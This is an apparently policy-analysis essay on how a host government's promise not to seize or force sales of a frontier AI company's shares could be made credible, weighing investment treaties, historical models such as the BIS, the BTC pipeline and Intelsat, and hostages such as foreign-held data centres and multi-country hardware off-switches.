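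The United States could also end the treaty. Under the 2012 model treaty, existing investments would keep their protection for ten years after it ended. The agreements with Singapore and South Korea have no clause extending protection in this way, and either side can end them on about six months' notice. A later statute could override them in American courts without notice, but a tribunal would still apply them while they were in force.

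### Winning the money and collecting it

If GIC won, the tribunal could award money or order the United States to return the shares. But the model treaty lets the government pay damages instead of returning them, so a fund that cared about influence over AI could not insist on getting its stake back.

The United States would probably pay an award, because refusing would make it harder for American companies to collect their own awards abroad. This is untested, because no tribunal is known to have ordered the US government to pay, although foreign investors, most of them Canadian, have brought roughly two dozen claims against it. The government won *Glamis* and *Methanex* on the merits and TC Energy's case on a question of timing. In 2003 it also defeated a claim by the Canadian funeral company Loewen, which had settled a lawsuit for $175 million after a Mississippi jury awarded $500 million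 against it. The tribunal called the trial a disgrace but rejected the claim, partly because Loewen had reorganised itself as an American company during the arbitration.

These cases are better evidence about regulation than about seizure, since none of the investors had lost shares in a nationalised company. But they show that a foreign fund should not expect much help from a treaty if the US government blacklists an AI company or restricts its products.

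The Yukos shareholders won awards against Russia, but Russia has refused to pay them. A Dutch court set the awards aside in 2016, an appeal court reinstated them in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025. By then the total had grown to more than $65 billion with interest, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Winning in the Dutch courts did not itself produce any money. The shareholders have to find Russian property elsewhere and persuade local courts to let them take it. In March 2026 the English Commercial Court dismissed Russia's objections to enforcement, except over legal costs of about $50 million (BCLP, *Latest Development in the USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga*, 2026). Russia avoided those costs by arguing that the shareholders had concealed documents from the tribunal (Mealey's, *English Judge Says Russia Must Pay $50B Oil Awards*, 2026). In Washington,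 the D.C. Circuit has allowed a similar case to resume (Michelman & Robinson, *D.C. Circuit Clears Way for $50 Billion Yukos Enforcement to Resume*), and the shareholders have also tried to freeze Russian assets in France and Belgium. The Polish think tank OSW (2025) considers their chances of recovering the full amount slim, because the sum is so large and Russia obstructs every attempt.

Most countries let creditors seize a foreign state's commercial property, but not its embassies, military equipment or central bank reserves. The US government owns little commercial property abroad, so if Congress refused to pay GIC's award, GIC would have trouble finding $6 billion of American assets that a court in Singapore or London would let it seize. Singapore could retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits, but it could have used that kind of diplomatic pressure without a treaty.

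### Whether treaties attract investment

If investors valued treaty protection highly, countries that signed treaties should receive noticeably more foreign investment. Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki (2020), in *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?*, combined 2,107 estimates from 74 studies to find out. The studies measured investment in different ways, so the three economists converted each result into a partial correlation, which measures how closely treaties and investment move together once the other factors in the study are held constant. They calculated it as

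r = t / √(t² + df)

where t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations minus the number of things the study estimated. A study with a t of 2 and 1,600 degrees of freedom gives r = 0.05. The result is statistically significant, but treaties account for only about 0.25 percent (r²) of the variation in investment that the other factors leave unexplained.

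| Estimate for bilateral investment treaties | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Simple average of 1,290 estimates | 0.047 |
| Average allowing for real differences between studies | 0.039 |
| Average of the 146 estimates with enough statistical power | 0.014 |
| After correcting for publication bias | 0.016 to 0.017 |
| Level below which an effect counts as very small | 0.07 |

Christian Bellak's earlier analysis of 40 studies suggested that publication bias, which arises when journals prefer studies that find an effect, greatly inflates estimates of how much treaties raise foreign investment. Before correction, the average estimates implied that a treaty raised foreign investment by between 4 and 13 percent. After correction, the estimated increase in yearly foreign investment was 2.3 percent.

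Brada and colleagues do not rule out a larger effect. Most of the studies had little chance of detecting a small effect, and estimates from the best methods were small but large enough to matter in practice. The effect also seemed stronger for investors from rich countries. The results may be weak because arbitration is poor insurance. A case can cost more than $5 million, investors have no better than an even chance of winning, and those who win are often awarded less than they claimed.

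This evidence applies only loosely to AI shares. The studies cover direct investment, which by convention means owning at least 10 percent of a company, whereas GIC owns about 1 percent of Anthropic. Many also concern developing countries with weak courts, where a treaty should make the most difference. A treaty with the United States might add even less, because American courts already protect property fairly well. It could add more if investors came to doubt those courts, or if it removed the security exception that makes current treaties so weak for AI.

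Gulf state funds invested a record $53.9 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly half of it in the United States (Belbagi, 2026, *Where will Gulf sovereign wealth funds focus their security investments?*). They did so even though none of the countries with the largest funds (Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait) has an agreement that lets its investors take the US government to arbitration. A better treaty might persuade the funds to pay more for their shares or hold them for longer. But Bostrom also wants foreign states to feel secure enough not to race for their own advanced AI, and studies of cross-border investment can't measure that.

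## Could a treaty written for one company do better?

The worst weakness of ordinary investment treaties is the essential-security exception, which could let the United States seize an AI company and call it a matter of national security. Governments have occasionally written treaties to protect a single organisation. The best of these has no such exception, and a treaty for an AI company could reuse much of its wording. But none of the organisations protected this way was nearly as tempting to seize as a leading AI company.

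### The Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, Switzerland, is a bank for central banks. Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan planned it in 1930 to handle the reparations that Germany owed after the First World War. They wanted it in a neutral country, so they signed a convention with Switzerland at The Hague. Switzerland agreed to grant the bank a charter with the force of law and "not to abrogate this Charter, not to amend or add to it" unless the other governments consented, according to BIS's *Basic Texts* (2019). The convention's original term was 15 years, but in June 1930 the governments extended it for as long as the bank exists.

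The charter covers two of Bostrom's three promises. The bank and its property are immune "in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, requisition, seizure and similar measures. The bank pays no tax on its capital or profits, and Switzerland can charge it other taxes only if ordinary Swiss banks also pay them. The bank's statutes (its internal rules) remain valid even if later Swiss law contradicts them. An international tribunal settles any dispute between Switzerland and the bank over the charter.

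The BIS is also a company with shares. Central banks could sell their shares to the public, and investors traded the French, Belgian and American issues in Paris and Zurich. A private owner received the same dividend per share as a central bank but had no vote, because each country's central bank or its nominee cast the votes for all the shares issued there. Anthropic's foreign shareholders are in a similar position.

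### How the bank fared in the Second World War

Switzerland kept its promise throughout the war, but most of the bank's property was outside its control. In September 1939, more than half of the bank's assets were in Germany, according to the BIS's *Introductory Note on the Bank for International Settlements 1930–1945* (1997). Switzerland also stayed neutral, so it never faced the hardest test, which would have been keeping its promise while fighting in the war itself.

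The United States was at war and had not signed the convention. Before the war it had turned down several member countries' request to guarantee that the bank's funds could move freely in wartime. In July 1942 it refused to let the bank transfer $1 million from New York to Switzerland, when American officials suspected that Germany and its allies controlled the bank. *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, a US government report, describes how the Treasury refused to release the bank's American funds without a settlement over looted gold. In 1948 the bank agreed to hand over 3,740 kilograms of gold, worth about $4.2 million, that Germany had stolen from other countries and used to pay the bank.

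The bank's immunity had already caused trouble where it did apply. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the Czechoslovak central bank ordered the BIS to move gold from a BIS account in London to one belonging to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The BIS obeyed, and it later emerged that the Czechoslovak officials had acted under duress, as the BIS acknowledges. Britain's finance minister, Sir John Simon, told Parliament that the treaties protecting the bank barred the government from stopping such a transfer. If an AI company had the same immunity, its host government could not lawfully stop it from sending its model weights to a hostile state.

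Some of the bank's owners did worse than the bank. From 1940 the central banks of Norway, Greece, Yugoslavia and the three Baltic states stopped receiving their dividends. From 1941 to 1944, while Germany occupied the Netherlands, the BIS paid the Dutch central bank's dividends through the Reichsbank.

The bank also nearly closed. In July 1944, governments at the Bretton Woods conference on the postwar monetary system called for its abolition as soon as possible. European central bankers lobbied to save it, and governments had dropped the idea by 1948. The convention stopped Switzerland from changing the bank's charter on its own, but all the governments together could still have closed the bank, and private shareholders would have had no say.

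### How private shareholders lost their shares

In January 2001 the BIS itself forced out its private shareholders, who owned 72,648 shares, about 14 percent of the total. It wanted only central banks as owners, partly because private shareholders had complicated its negotiations with governments over tax and legal immunities. It paid 16,000 Swiss francs a share, which it said was at least roughly double the market price. Three shareholders took the BIS to the tribunal that the 1930 agreements had created.

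One of the private shareholders argued that the bank had no right to take the shares. Twelve articles of the bank's statutes can be changed only with a new Swiss law and the consent of the other governments, but the rule on who may own shares is not among them. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award on the Lawfulness of the Recall* (2002) concluded that this special procedure existed to protect the central banks and Switzerland. The bank could therefore remove the private shareholders by an ordinary amendment, on which they had no vote, as long as it compensated them.

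The shareholders did win another 9,052.90 francs a share, according to BIS's *Shares withdrawal*, because the tribunal valued each share at 70 percent of its portion of the bank's net assets (what the bank owned minus what it owed). This brought the total per share to three or four times the earlier market price.

Under the same formula, investors in an AI company would lose most of the value of their shares, because most of that value comes from expected profits. If a company had a market value of $1.5 trillion and net assets of $300 billion, shareholders would receive 70 percent of the net assets, or $210 billion, which is 14 cents for each dollar of market value. A treaty for an AI company should therefore require payment at the market price. It should also include the rules on share ownership among the terms that the host government and the other shareholders cannot change alone.

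### The Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan pipeline

The Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan pipeline carries oil 1,767 kilometres from Azerbaijan through Georgia to the Turkish coast. A consortium led by BP planned to build it for $3.6 billion, according to the Azerbaijan State News Agency. Once it was built, any of the three governments could have demanded more money, so the investors wanted protection from all three before construction began.

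They got it through a treaty and a set of contracts. In November 1999 the three countries signed a treaty promising each other to support the pipeline. Each government also signed a contract, called a host government agreement, with the consortium. *The BTC Intergovernmental and Host Government Agreements* (2002) explains that the countries' treaty obligations to each other are the basis for their promises in the contracts. If Georgia broke its promises, the consortium could seek damages under the contract, and Azerbaijan and Turkey could complain under the treaty.

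The contracts contained stabilisation clauses, which freeze the law that applies to a project or require payment if a later law harms it. Turkey agreed to compensate the consortium for changes in national or international law that upset the project's "economic equilibrium". If a new Turkish safety law had cost the consortium $30 million a year, Turkey would have had to pay it that amount every year. The agreement could last up to 60 years.

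Amnesty International UK's *Human rights on the line* (2003) objected that this would make Turkey pay for protecting people who lived near the pipeline. The only exception was for an "imminent, material threat" to safety, health or the environment, whereas European human rights law requires governments to take precautions much earlier. Amnesty proposed a clause to stop anyone from applying the contract in a way that made it harder for Turkey to meet its human rights obligations.

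The consortium had reason to listen, because campaigners were trying to stop public development banks from funding the pipeline. In September 2003 the pipeline company signed a binding undertaking not to claim compensation when governments regulated human rights, health, safety or the environment, provided the rules were no stricter than certain international standards. Amnesty welcomed the change, though the *Statement in response to the BTC Human Rights Undertaking* still raised concerns. After an official complaint against BP, the UK National Contact Point's *Revised final statement on specific instance* found that the company had not undermined the governments' ability to deal with serious threats.

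None of the three governments has seized the pipeline, which still carries oil after an explosion in Turkey and a war in Georgia, both in August 2008. But the treaty is only one possible reason they haven't. Turkey's section would be almost useless without oil from Azerbaijan, and both countries owned part of the pipeline through their state oil companies. By contrast, if the United States seized an AI company, it could keep running the models on American soil without anyone's help, at least until it needed new chips.

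The 2003 change suits Bostrom's model, in which the host government must remain free to regulate. Suppose the United States required three months of safety testing before any developer released a new model, and this cost Anthropic $5 billion a year. Under Turkey's original clause, the government would owe Anthropic the $5 billion. With an exception like the one from 2003, it would owe nothing if the rule met an agreed standard. Governments could point to existing European and World Bank standards for pipelines, but advanced AI has no equally settled standards, so the treaty would have to name a body to set them.

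### Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite consortium, is an example of many states owning one business together. Under interim agreements signed in 1964, an American company called Comsat held 61 percent, and its share could not fall below 50.6 percent however many countries joined. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites and capped each member's vote at 40 percent. If Brazil's share of the traffic rose from 2 to 4 percent, for example, it had to invest more and received more of the profits and votes.

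The US government never seized Intelsat, which had its headquarters in Washington, but Congress could put pressure on it in another way because the United States was its largest market. Intelsat's members were already planning to turn it into an ordinary company, and in 2000 Congress threatened to restrict its American business if they did not do so quickly. They completed the change in 2001 and received shares in the new company, which private equity firms bought in 2005 for about $5 billion, including debt. The members kept their money, but their governments lost control of the organisation. A treaty that only banned seizure would not protect an AI company against similar pressure.

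### Two plans for multinational AI development

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, proposes an international project modelled mainly on Intelsat in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would found the project with eight allies (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Together they would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop AGI for the project.

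The United States would own 52 percent of the project and the other founders 15 percent between them. Countries that did not join but followed its rules would receive 10 percent, and new members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies could buy shares too, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

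The two-thirds vote might restrain the United States less than it appears to. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares did not count in the total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the votes. It could then pass major decisions alone, unless five other founders also had to agree. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves out that requirement. Any treaty based on the plan should restore it, because amending the treaty is a major decision.

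In addition to votes, Forethought proposes that the project split the encrypted model weights among its founders and give each founder a way to shut down the project's data centres. Several founders are also essential to making advanced chips and could threaten to stop supplying the United States.

The plan would give foreign states a firmer stake in AI than shares in a private company would, but could hurt investors who already own them. Members would ban anyone from training a model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's permission, and the project would own the models it paid for. Anthropic's shares could lose much of their value if the project chose OpenAI instead. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress, and its author has become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

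*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an AI governance group at Oxford, proposes that mid-sized economies with AI expertise pool their computing power, researchers and data to build their own models without the United States. Members would then depend less on American promises about companies such as Anthropic.

But the blueprint recommends a few core facilities shared by a larger number of countries, so the countries hosting them could still seize them from the rest. It proposes no voting shares or treaty text that would prevent this. The members would also still need advanced chips, many of which American companies sell. The partnership might be most useful as a bargaining tool, since the United States would have more reason to keep its promises to foreign investors if their governments could invest elsewhere.

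### Clauses an AI company's treaty could borrow

The best treaty for an AI company would combine parts of these agreements and change most of them.

| Clause | Model | Change needed for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| No seizure in peace or war | BIS | Cover shares and votes too, but let the government stop dangerous work and exports |
| No change to the charter without other governments' consent | BIS | Require foreign shareholders' consent as well |
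| No tax that comparable companies do not pay | BIS | Drop the exemption from tax on profits, and cover taxes on foreign shareholders |
| A tribunal that can issue urgent orders and rule even if one side stays away | BIS | Let shareholders bring claims against the host government |
| Payment if a later law harms the company | Pipeline | Exempt safety rules that meet an agreed standard |
| Approval of major changes by two-thirds of the founding states | Forethought | Apply it to the treaty, not to the running of the company |

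None of the agreements offers a good model for the third promise, not to force foreign owners to sell. The BIS convention came closest to covering shareholders, but it let the bank buy them out against their will. The treaty would therefore need a new clause, which could guarantee each registered investor's right to keep its shares, subject to the narrow exceptions for espionage and war suggested earlier.

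American law would also weaken the treaty. The charter of the BIS takes precedence over future Swiss laws, but American judges would follow a later act of Congress even if the treaty copied the charter's wording. The treaty should therefore come with contracts that entitle investors to damages. It should also have no withdrawal clause, because international law does not normally let a country leave a treaty without one unless the parties intended to allow it. A president might withdraw anyway, but would then clearly be breaking the treaty.

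### Whether the treaty could withstand the temptation

The success of these organisations is weak evidence that a similar treaty would protect an AI company, because they were worth much less than an AI company is. The table applies the earlier formula for when a government keeps its word, again counting next year's dollar as 95 cents. It shows the smallest yearly loss that would leave a host government worse off if it seized the whole organisation without payment.

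| Organisation | Approximate value | Yearly loss needed to deter seizure |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, resources in 1940 | $154 million (roughly $3.5 billion today) | $8 million |
| BIS, net assets in 2001 | $12 billion | $630 million |
| Pipeline, planned cost | $3.6 billion | $190 million |
| Intelsat, 2005 sale | $5 billion | $260 million |
| Anthropic, at its listing price | $1.5 trillion | $79 billion |

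The older organisations were even less tempting to seize than these figures suggest, because Switzerland could not have reached most of the bank's assets and Turkey could have taken only its own section of the pipeline. Bad publicity and a few lost investments might have been enough to deter either country. When Anthropic listed, it was worth more than 400 times the pipeline's planned cost, and control of its models could also have military value.

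A treaty could still raise the cost of a seizure. Suppose that breaking it would cost the United States an extra $20 billion a year in lost trade and investment. If that continued indefinitely, it would be equivalent to losing $380 billion today. If foreigners owned 20 percent of Anthropic, their shares would be worth $300 billion at the listing price, so the loss would outweigh the gain from taking them without payment. But it would be far less than the gain from taking the whole company. Such a treaty is therefore better suited to preventing a seizure of foreigners' shares than to preventing nationalisation.

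Even that protection could disappear as the company grew. If Anthropic became ten times as valuable, the foreign shares would be worth $3 trillion, and a penalty of $20 billion a year would be far too small to deter a seizure. The penalty would have to grow with the company, which is more likely if the other signatories control something the United States cannot easily replace. The Netherlands, for example, has the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government could lawfully stop the supply and servicing of those machines after a seizure, the threat would become more serious as AI became more valuable, at least until the United States could make such machines itself.

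## Can ownership, asset location or hardware back up the promise?

A Dutch threat to stop servicing chip-making machines would not depend on a court or on the good faith of the United States. The supply of machines would be a kind of hostage, meaning something valuable that one side of a bargain can withhold or destroy if the other breaks its word. Three of Bostrom's suggestions would create similar hostages involving the AI company itself. Influential people could own its shares, the company could keep some assets abroad, and foreign governments could hold the keys to a switch that stops its data centres.

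### How a hostage supports a promise

The economist Oliver Williamson applied this old idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). Suppose a supplier is thinking of building a plant that only one customer can use. Once it is built, the customer can demand a lower price, much as a government can demand more from a finished mine. The supplier is more likely to build if the customer first puts up something it would lose by cheating, such as a bond. Williamson said in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), that some trades never happen without such assurances. He also mentioned Mesopotamian tablets from around 1750 BC on which rulers called for curses on themselves if they broke a treaty.

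If a hostage is worth H to the government and the holder will carry out the threat with probability p, breaking the promise through a seizure costs the government an extra pH on average. A $100 billion hostage adds only $20 billion if there is a one in five chance that the holder would act. That chance may well be low if destroying the hostage would also hurt the holder.

The holder may also be tempted to keep the hostage. In an example from Williamson's 1983 paper, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the less attractive one as a hostage, because the other side has less reason to keep her. By this reasoning, a data centre in Abu Dhabi is a risky hostage, since it would be useful to whoever seized it. A switch that can only turn a data centre off is safer in this respect, though its holders could still use it for extortion.

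### Ownership by influential people

Bostrom compares his proposal to what multinational companies do when they build expensive infrastructure in countries with uncertain rule of law. They sometimes invite prominent local business families to invest, so that a seizure would also hurt people with influence over the government.

Some evidence suggests that companies value such partners. Witold Henisz's *The Institutional Environment for Multinational Investment* (2000) examined 3,389 overseas manufacturing operations of 461 companies. Political risk made companies more inclined to take a local partner, but less so when the partner could easily exploit them, since a well-connected partner can also turn the government against the foreign company. The study doesn't show whether the partners prevented any seizures.

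A local partner may protect foreign investors only as long as it has political influence. In the 1990s, American and Japanese investors built the Paiton power station in Indonesia with a local partner linked to President Suharto's family. After Suharto fell in 1998, the state electricity company used that connection against the investors, alleging corruption when it went to court to cancel its contract with the power station. The investors eventually accepted about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of more than 8.

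Spreading shares more widely might reduce resentment. In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government sold shares in British Telecom and British Gas to millions of small investors. The Labour Party had opposed the sales, but it left both companies in private ownership after taking office in 1997. Wide share ownership may have helped to prevent renationalisation, but the Labour government still collected a one-off windfall tax of about £5.2 billion from privatised utilities.

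It would be hard to give most Americans a financial reason to oppose a seizure. Suppose the government took Anthropic without paying anyone and divided its $1.5 trillion value equally among 340 million Americans. Each would receive about $4,400, so only people with more than that invested in the company would lose. According to Bostrom, the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of publicly traded shares. If Americans held 80 percent of Anthropic in the same pattern, those outside the top 1 percent would own an average of about $1,600 each. Even if all Americans owned equal amounts, each would have about $3,500 and still gain, because the seizure would also take the foreigners' 20 percent. The Takings Clause rules out seizure without compensation, but a heavy tax could have a similar effect.

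Bostrom relies more on shareholders' influence than on their number, since a few thousand wealthy shareholders can lobby harder than millions of people who each stand to gain a little. But he recognises that people who feel left out could resent a wholly private AI company. He therefore wants states, pension funds and perhaps a fund controlled by the United Nations to own some of the shares, and suggests that the company could provide some of its tools free or at cost. These measures would probably reduce resentment, but they seem unlikely to remove it if the company also put many people out of work.

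Officials who own shares might also oppose safety rules that would lower the share price. US law bars most executive branch officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, but the ban does not cover the president or members of Congress, who would decide on a nationalisation.

Having American shareholders protects foreign shareholders least against forced divestment, which could even benefit the Americans. Influential foreign owners have no vote in the United States, so they are better placed to discourage their own governments from sabotaging an American company than to influence the US government.

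### Moving assets abroad

The Nexperia dispute shows that a company's assets in another country can give that country leverage over a government that intervenes in the company. China blocked exports from the chipmaker's Dongguan plant, which put pressure on the Dutch minister. He suspended his order within two months, but the Dutch court kept its own measures in place.

Bostrom suggests that an AI company could place data centres and intellectual property, including model weights, outside the United States. If the US government broke its promise, the countries that hosted these assets could seize them as a last resort. The US government might then decide that a company it could only partly capture was not worth taking.

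This works much less well for model weights than for a factory or an oil field, because weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. If Anthropic kept one copy in Singapore and the US government seized another in California, the government would have the whole model. The Singapore copy might let a successor company carry on serving customers, which would protect some of the shareholders' money. But the US government would lose nothing if that copy were destroyed, so threatening to destroy it wouldn't deter a seizure. The copy would also soon go out of date unless the researchers who improved the model moved abroad too.

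Placing legal ownership of the technology in overseas holding companies, which Bostrom mentions, would also do little to back up the promise. US law already lets the government use anyone's patents and copyrighted works if it pays reasonable compensation, and American courts can order an American company to retrieve files that it controls abroad. The assets would be safer with a foreign trustee who did not take orders from the company's managers.

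Data centres cannot be copied, so keeping them abroad protects against seizure better than keeping model weights there. Suppose an AI company has $400 billion of data centres, a quarter of them abroad. A US seizure might not capture the $100 billion worth abroad, and the company would have less computing power to serve its customers. But the government would still gain the other $300 billion worth, along with the weights and most of the staff.

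### Export controls

The US government can also stop assets from leaving the country. In January 2025, the Commerce Department published a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with exceptions for companies from close allies. It abandoned the rule in May 2025, but its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that it could still restrict foreign access to a model. A host government that wanted to back its promise with assets held abroad would therefore have to promise export licences too.

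Political pressure is making it harder to move advanced chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers were getting computers containing its chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman as saying that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut." Days earlier, Nvidia had said it would make certain overseas cloud providers verify where its chips were, according to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026).

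Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would require a way to check where advanced chips are, for example through inspections or signals from the chips themselves. In November 2026 the Senate was considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill. The semiconductor industry's trade association said the requirement might not be feasible, but a sponsor of the bill said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him it could be done (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

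Location checks might make American officials more willing to let chips go to friendly countries, but they could also make the chips less useful as hostages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for "region locking", which would disable a chip if nobody could verify its location. If the United States controlled such a lock, it could seize an AI company at home and then disable the company's data centres in Abu Dhabi before the local government could use them.

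### Data embassies

Once the assets are abroad, investors have to trust the second country as well as the first. A data embassy is one way to limit the second country's power. It is a data centre that the host government agrees to leave under another state's control.

Estonia set up the first data embassy, in Luxembourg, under an agreement the two countries signed in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases there, such as its population and land registers, so the state can keep working if an attack or invasion destroys the originals. The agreement is partly modelled on the rules that protect diplomatic missions. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian premises without permission, and the servers are immune from search and requisition.

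Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would extend the idea to private companies. It describes three kinds of hub. In the first, a foreign government could run a hub for its own use, as Estonia does. In the second, a private operator could run one under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and a partner state the operator chooses, and that state's law would apply inside. In the third, a Saudi provider could host customers' data under a foreign state's law, and Saudi courts would help that state's courts enforce their orders.

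Both arrangements protect a foreign state's authority over its data, which may not be what investors in an American AI company need. If Anthropic put its weights in a Saudi hub governed by American law, a US court could order the company to hand them over, and the Saudi courts might help. To avoid this, the hub would have to operate under the law of a third country, such as Singapore, and both Saudi Arabia and Singapore would have to promise not to enforce a US seizure. Investors would then depend on two foreign governments. Saudi Arabia is trying to become an AI power and would have obvious uses for a leading model, whereas Luxembourg has little reason to want Estonia's land register.

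### A switch that several countries control

Hardware might let foreign governments shut down data centres inside the United States. In Bostrom's scheme, each of M countries receives a cryptographic key and uses it to send signed messages to the data centres from time to time. The data centres keep running only while they receive messages from at least N of the countries.

With nine key-holders and four messages required, five countries could refuse to sign and the other four would keep the system running. If a sixth refused, only three messages would arrive and the data centres would stop. With M key-holders and N required messages, halting the system takes M − N + 1 refusals. Here that is 9 − 4 + 1 = 6, or two-thirds of the key-holders, the same proportion as in Bostrom's example.

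| Messages required out of nine | Countries needed to halt the system | Keys the US would need to keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

The last two columns add up to ten, so making the switch harder to misuse also makes it easier for the US government to defeat. If the system needs only four messages, the United States could seize the company and keep it running by winning over four allies or stealing four keys. If it needs all nine, any one country could stop the company, possibly by accident. If each country had a 1 percent chance of failing to send its message in a given period, a system that needed all nine messages would stop in about 9 percent of periods, while one that needed four would almost never stop by accident.

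The switch would also work better against some broken promises than others. A nationalisation would hurt investors from all nine countries, so six of them might well act together. But if the United States forced only Singapore's GIC to sell, Singapore would have to persuade five countries that had lost nothing to stop an AI service their own businesses might use. Halting the data centres would also reduce the value of the shares those countries' investors still held.

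### How ready the hardware is

No system for shared cryptographic control of training runs exists. Ansari rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative, and rates this one speculative because nobody has built a prototype. Designers still have to work out who would manage the keys and what should happen if a country stops responding. Ansari rates off-switches inside chips one step higher, as plausible but still requiring research.

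*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling circuitry that the chip needs. A block generates a random number and sends it out for approval. Whoever holds the signing key returns a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one. The licence adds to an allowance that falls with every operation, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. The switch withholds permission because a shutdown signal might never reach a chip whose owner had disconnected it from the internet. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

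The time needed to develop and spread such mechanisms is a greater obstacle than the space they take up on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. If the work had begun in 2026, the chips would reach that point in roughly 2031 to 2034. Until then, the United States could copy a seized model onto older chips without the switch.

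Simpler methods, such as cutting the power, already work, but they depend on who controls the building. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include kill switches, and they regard cutting the power to a whole data centre as a reliable last resort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also lists unplugging the data centre, and warns that chip mechanisms able to resist an adversary may be hard to design. In Bostrom's scheme, the adversary would be the US government itself, which could remove foreign inspectors from a data centre in Texas and turn the power back on.

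### Tampering, stolen keys and extortion

A host government that physically held the chips could try to cut out the security blocks. In Petrie's design, it would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, that would mean more than 500 million precise edits, which even a government would struggle to make.

The United States would have an easier option because Nvidia is an American company. The government could order Nvidia to leave the blocks out of new chips or secretly install a way around them. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips. An audit might catch a hidden flaw, but it could not stop the government from openly replacing the chips, so the switch might only delay a successful seizure by a year or two.

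Stealing the signing keys would be quicker. Anyone with enough of them could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends secure storage, backups in several places and different keys for different batches of chips. Licences should also last a few days so that a broken connection does not stop the chips, but this would give the host government those days to copy the weights after a seizure.

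Key-holders could also misuse the switch when the United States had kept its promises. Six countries might demand cheaper access to AI or lower tariffs, and the threat would be serious if hospitals and banks relied on the data centres. The US armed forces would be very unlikely to accept the switch in systems they used. As a safeguard, key-holders could be allowed to withhold messages only after an independent tribunal had found a breach, but the chips could not verify the ruling unless the tribunal had its own key. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a baseline set of rules that chips could fall back on, which might keep essential services running during a dispute.

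Forethought proposes giving every founding member of an international AI project access to a kill switch, but concedes that the United States might not accept this. It suggests a milder version in which each country owns some of the project's chips and can destroy only those. A country with 5 percent of the chips could then threaten only 5 percent of the computing power, and would destroy its own property by carrying out the threat. That makes extortion less attractive, but the smaller threat would also do less to deter the United States.

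### Splitting the weights

Forethought also proposes dividing the encrypted weights among the founding members, perhaps with Shamir's secret sharing. In a simple version, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each country receives one other point on the line. Any two countries can draw the line and find the secret, but a country with only one point can't, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. With a curve that takes four points to determine, four countries would have to cooperate.

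Splitting the weights would make them a real hostage as long as the United States had no complete copy. But a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and its operator could copy them then. Some chips can hide data even from their operator, but Ansari notes that such systems are generally not designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks. Splitting would therefore protect a stored model much better than one that American customers were using every day.

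### If the host stopped caring about its reputation

If advanced AI left the United States with little need for foreign goodwill, foreign investors would have to rely on hostages alone.

Ownership would still have some effect, because American shareholders could fund a president's opponents whatever foreigners thought. But they would have little reason to do so if the government paid them in full or took only foreigners' shares. The government still couldn't seize data centres abroad, but losing the $100 billion worth in the earlier example would hardly deter it from taking a company worth $1.5 trillion.

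A working switch would offer the most protection, since it would reduce what the government gained from a seizure. If American courts still enforced the Takings Clause, the government would have to pay about $1.5 trillion for a company whose data centres had stopped. But the switch would have to be very hard to remove. Ansari thinks a realistic standard is hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, but this would not deter a government that no longer cared whether its tampering was discovered. No switch would deter a government that was seizing the company to shut it down.

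## Should a government give up these powers?

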